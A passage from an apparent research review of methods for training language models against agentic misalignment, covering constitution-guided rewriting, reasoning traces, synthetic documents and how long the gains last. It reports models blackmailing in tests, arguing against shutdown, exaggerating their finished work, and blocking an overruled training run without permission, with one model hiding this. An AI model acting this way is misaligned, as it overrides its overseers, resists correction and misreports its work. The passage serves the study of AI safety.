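6. It rereads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it better.

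Leaving out step 4 raised the misalignment rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, almost as high as before any of this training.

That second result is surprising, because the responses from step 5 already came from a model with instructions to follow the constitution. A similar temporary instruction had been enough to lower the rate to 3% with honeypots, but with advice, nearly all of the benefit came from the rewriting. Kutasov and colleagues don't report what the rewriting changed, so the added benefit could have come from fuller reasons, better judgement or more practical suggestions.

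Sonnet 4 could improve its own responses when given the relevant section of the constitution, so the rewriting didn't require a stronger teacher.

### Reasons in the reply and reasons in the trace

All of these datasets were made with extended thinking off, so Claude doesn't write a separate reasoning trace before replying. Instead, it explains to the user in the reply itself why it chose or recommended something. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if a developer put the same reasons into a hidden trace, as OpenAI does with its safety policies.

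The two can have similar effects in practice. The blackmail test prompts the model to deliberate in writing before it acts, so a habit of explaining itself can influence what it does next.

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) did train on traces. They had Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, invent pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether the assistant had permission to act. They then put the model through the imitation stage of deliberative alignment, using a written set of principles as the policy and the model itself as the judge. Its misalignment rate, averaged over scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die, fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

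When the researchers switched off thinking during the test, the trained model's rate rose to 38.4%, compared with 84.0% for the original model. So the training changed the model's behavior even without a reasoning trace, but much of the improvement depended on writing one.

This is the closest thing to an outside replication of the advice experiment. Both teams trained models on dilemmas in ordinary conversation and found that they behaved better as agents, but the improvement was uneven. On AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent goes in carrying out harmful requests, the Qwen model's score fell only from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100.

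### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught Claude the constitution through text that resembles pretraining material. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories describe the characters' thoughts, so they can show why the characters act as they do. None of them was aimed at the blackmail test.

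Training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% and 3% for Sonnet 4, because they cover blackmail alone and come from models with much less safety training.

The researchers then tested whether such gains would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, one with ordinary training and three also trained on documents about the constitution, and then trained all four with rewards for harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better throughout.

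Since those rewards encouraged good conduct, the result doesn't show what long reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics would do. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that even harmless supervised fine-tuning can undo much of this kind of training. They studied two Qwen models that other researchers had trained to approach questions through a philosophy of impermanence, which made the models less likely to harm people to protect themselves. After further training on ordinary instructions, the model that had learned only from sample responses lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the model that had first trained on documents lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that training on documents makes the behaviour last longer.

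Training on responses by Claude had also reduced the Qwen model's general ability. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from about 70% to 48%. When de la Fuente and Conmy repeated the training with about 3,000 of the model's own answers to ordinary questions mixed in, it scored 68.7% and its misalignment rate was only 4%. Adding such answers afterwards restored the score but removed most of the good behaviour.

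### Did the reasons make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The honeypot comparison supports this, since the assistant refuses the bait in both sets of transcripts but only the set with more reasoning worked well. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) offers separate evidence that copying safe conduct is not enough. It reports that models learned to imitate a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one on familiar tasks, but carried the safe behaviour over to new tasks much less well.

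But besides changing the reasons, the extra instruction made the assistant more open about its doubts, more respectful of human decisions and more inclined to look for a legitimate way to object. Any of these could have helped. The step that rewrote the advice has the same problem, because a response that fits the constitution better may be better in every respect.

Kutasov and colleagues mention another result that stated reasons can't explain. They added text to the training prompts telling the model to stop at nothing to reach its goals, and paired these prompts with highly aligned responses. This lowered the misalignment rate more, although the added text gave the model no reason to behave well.

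A cleaner test would train one model on a set of responses and another on the same responses with only the reasons removed. De la Fuente and Conmy tried something close to this with small Qwen models. They first trained a model on 150 math problems with the final answer in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas.

| First sentence of each training response | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
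|---|---|
| None added | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| A remark that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |

Stating the habit made it carry over almost completely. However, the added sentence states a rule without explaining it, and a remark that never mentions boxes produced more than half of the effect. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5% and 44.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this, but it shows that comparing examples with and without added text can overstate the value of the text's content.

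Their second experiment kept the advice the same and changed the reasons. When the question is whether to kill a harmless spider, for example, one response recommends moving it outside because it may be able to suffer, and the other because doing so makes less mess. Models trained on the first kind of response showed more concern for animals on new questions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test scored how much concern the model expressed, which is what those responses had demonstrated.

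The third experiment tested an undesirable trait by training models on responses that favoured keeping an AI in operation. The models whose training responses gave the most explicit personal reasons argued hardest against being shut down. The comparison responses still contained practical arguments for keeping the AI running, so this experiment didn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons either, but it suggests that stated reasons can strengthen bad behaviour as well as good.

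Zhang and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of reasons from the effect of detail. They varied the principles they gave their Qwen model for writing the training responses. Explaining the values behind the principles reduced misalignment about as much as adding more specific rules, and bare headings reduced it less. Detailed guidance seems to have helped whether or not it explained why. But in every version the model wrote out its own reasoning before it replied, so the models trained on its responses may have learned from reasons that the rules didn't contain.

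There is good evidence that responses with careful reasoning about values make better training data than responses that only show the right action. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reasons themselves, because nobody has published a comparison that removes only the explanations from the honeypot transcripts and keeps the improved conduct.

### Limits of the tests

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots very similar to the test, so their results are weak evidence of how well good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not train later models on these honeypots, but their training data may have included discussion of the test, which had received wide attention by then. The experiments avoided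 this problem because they used models that Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the blackmail study.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that three honeypot tests and a broader assessment cover only some of the ways a model could do harm. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized Claude models, using Anthropic's training methods and constitution, so other developers may get different results. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

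Outside critics raised different concerns. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which appeared before Anthropic's results, argues that current models often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. A model could do this and still get a perfect score on a test for blackmail. The Next Web (2026) was sceptical of the idea that Claude had been acting out a fictional role, since a victim would suffer the same harm either way. That is true, but the explanation matters to a developer deciding what to train on.

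### New scenarios in summer 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic with substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but reports other kinds of misbehaviour in new scenarios. In one, the tested model is a research agent at an AI company. Its team plans a training run that will remove some of a model's internal representations related to introspection. The agent has objected out of concern for that model's welfare, and the team has overruled it.

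Five Claude models, Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, sometimes blocked or altered the run without permission, and they told the team each time. The number of runs in which they did so ranged from 2 of 20 for Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

The Claude models were honest about what they did but did not always accept a human decision they disagreed with. Teaching a model to reason about ethics might make it more willing to act on its own conclusions. These runs can't show that Anthropic's training had this effect, because models from other companies also intervened openly, including GPT-5.5 in 7 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 10.

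Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted this situation mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may expose some models' weaknesses more than others'. Twenty runs is also a small sample, and a result of 2 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 30%.
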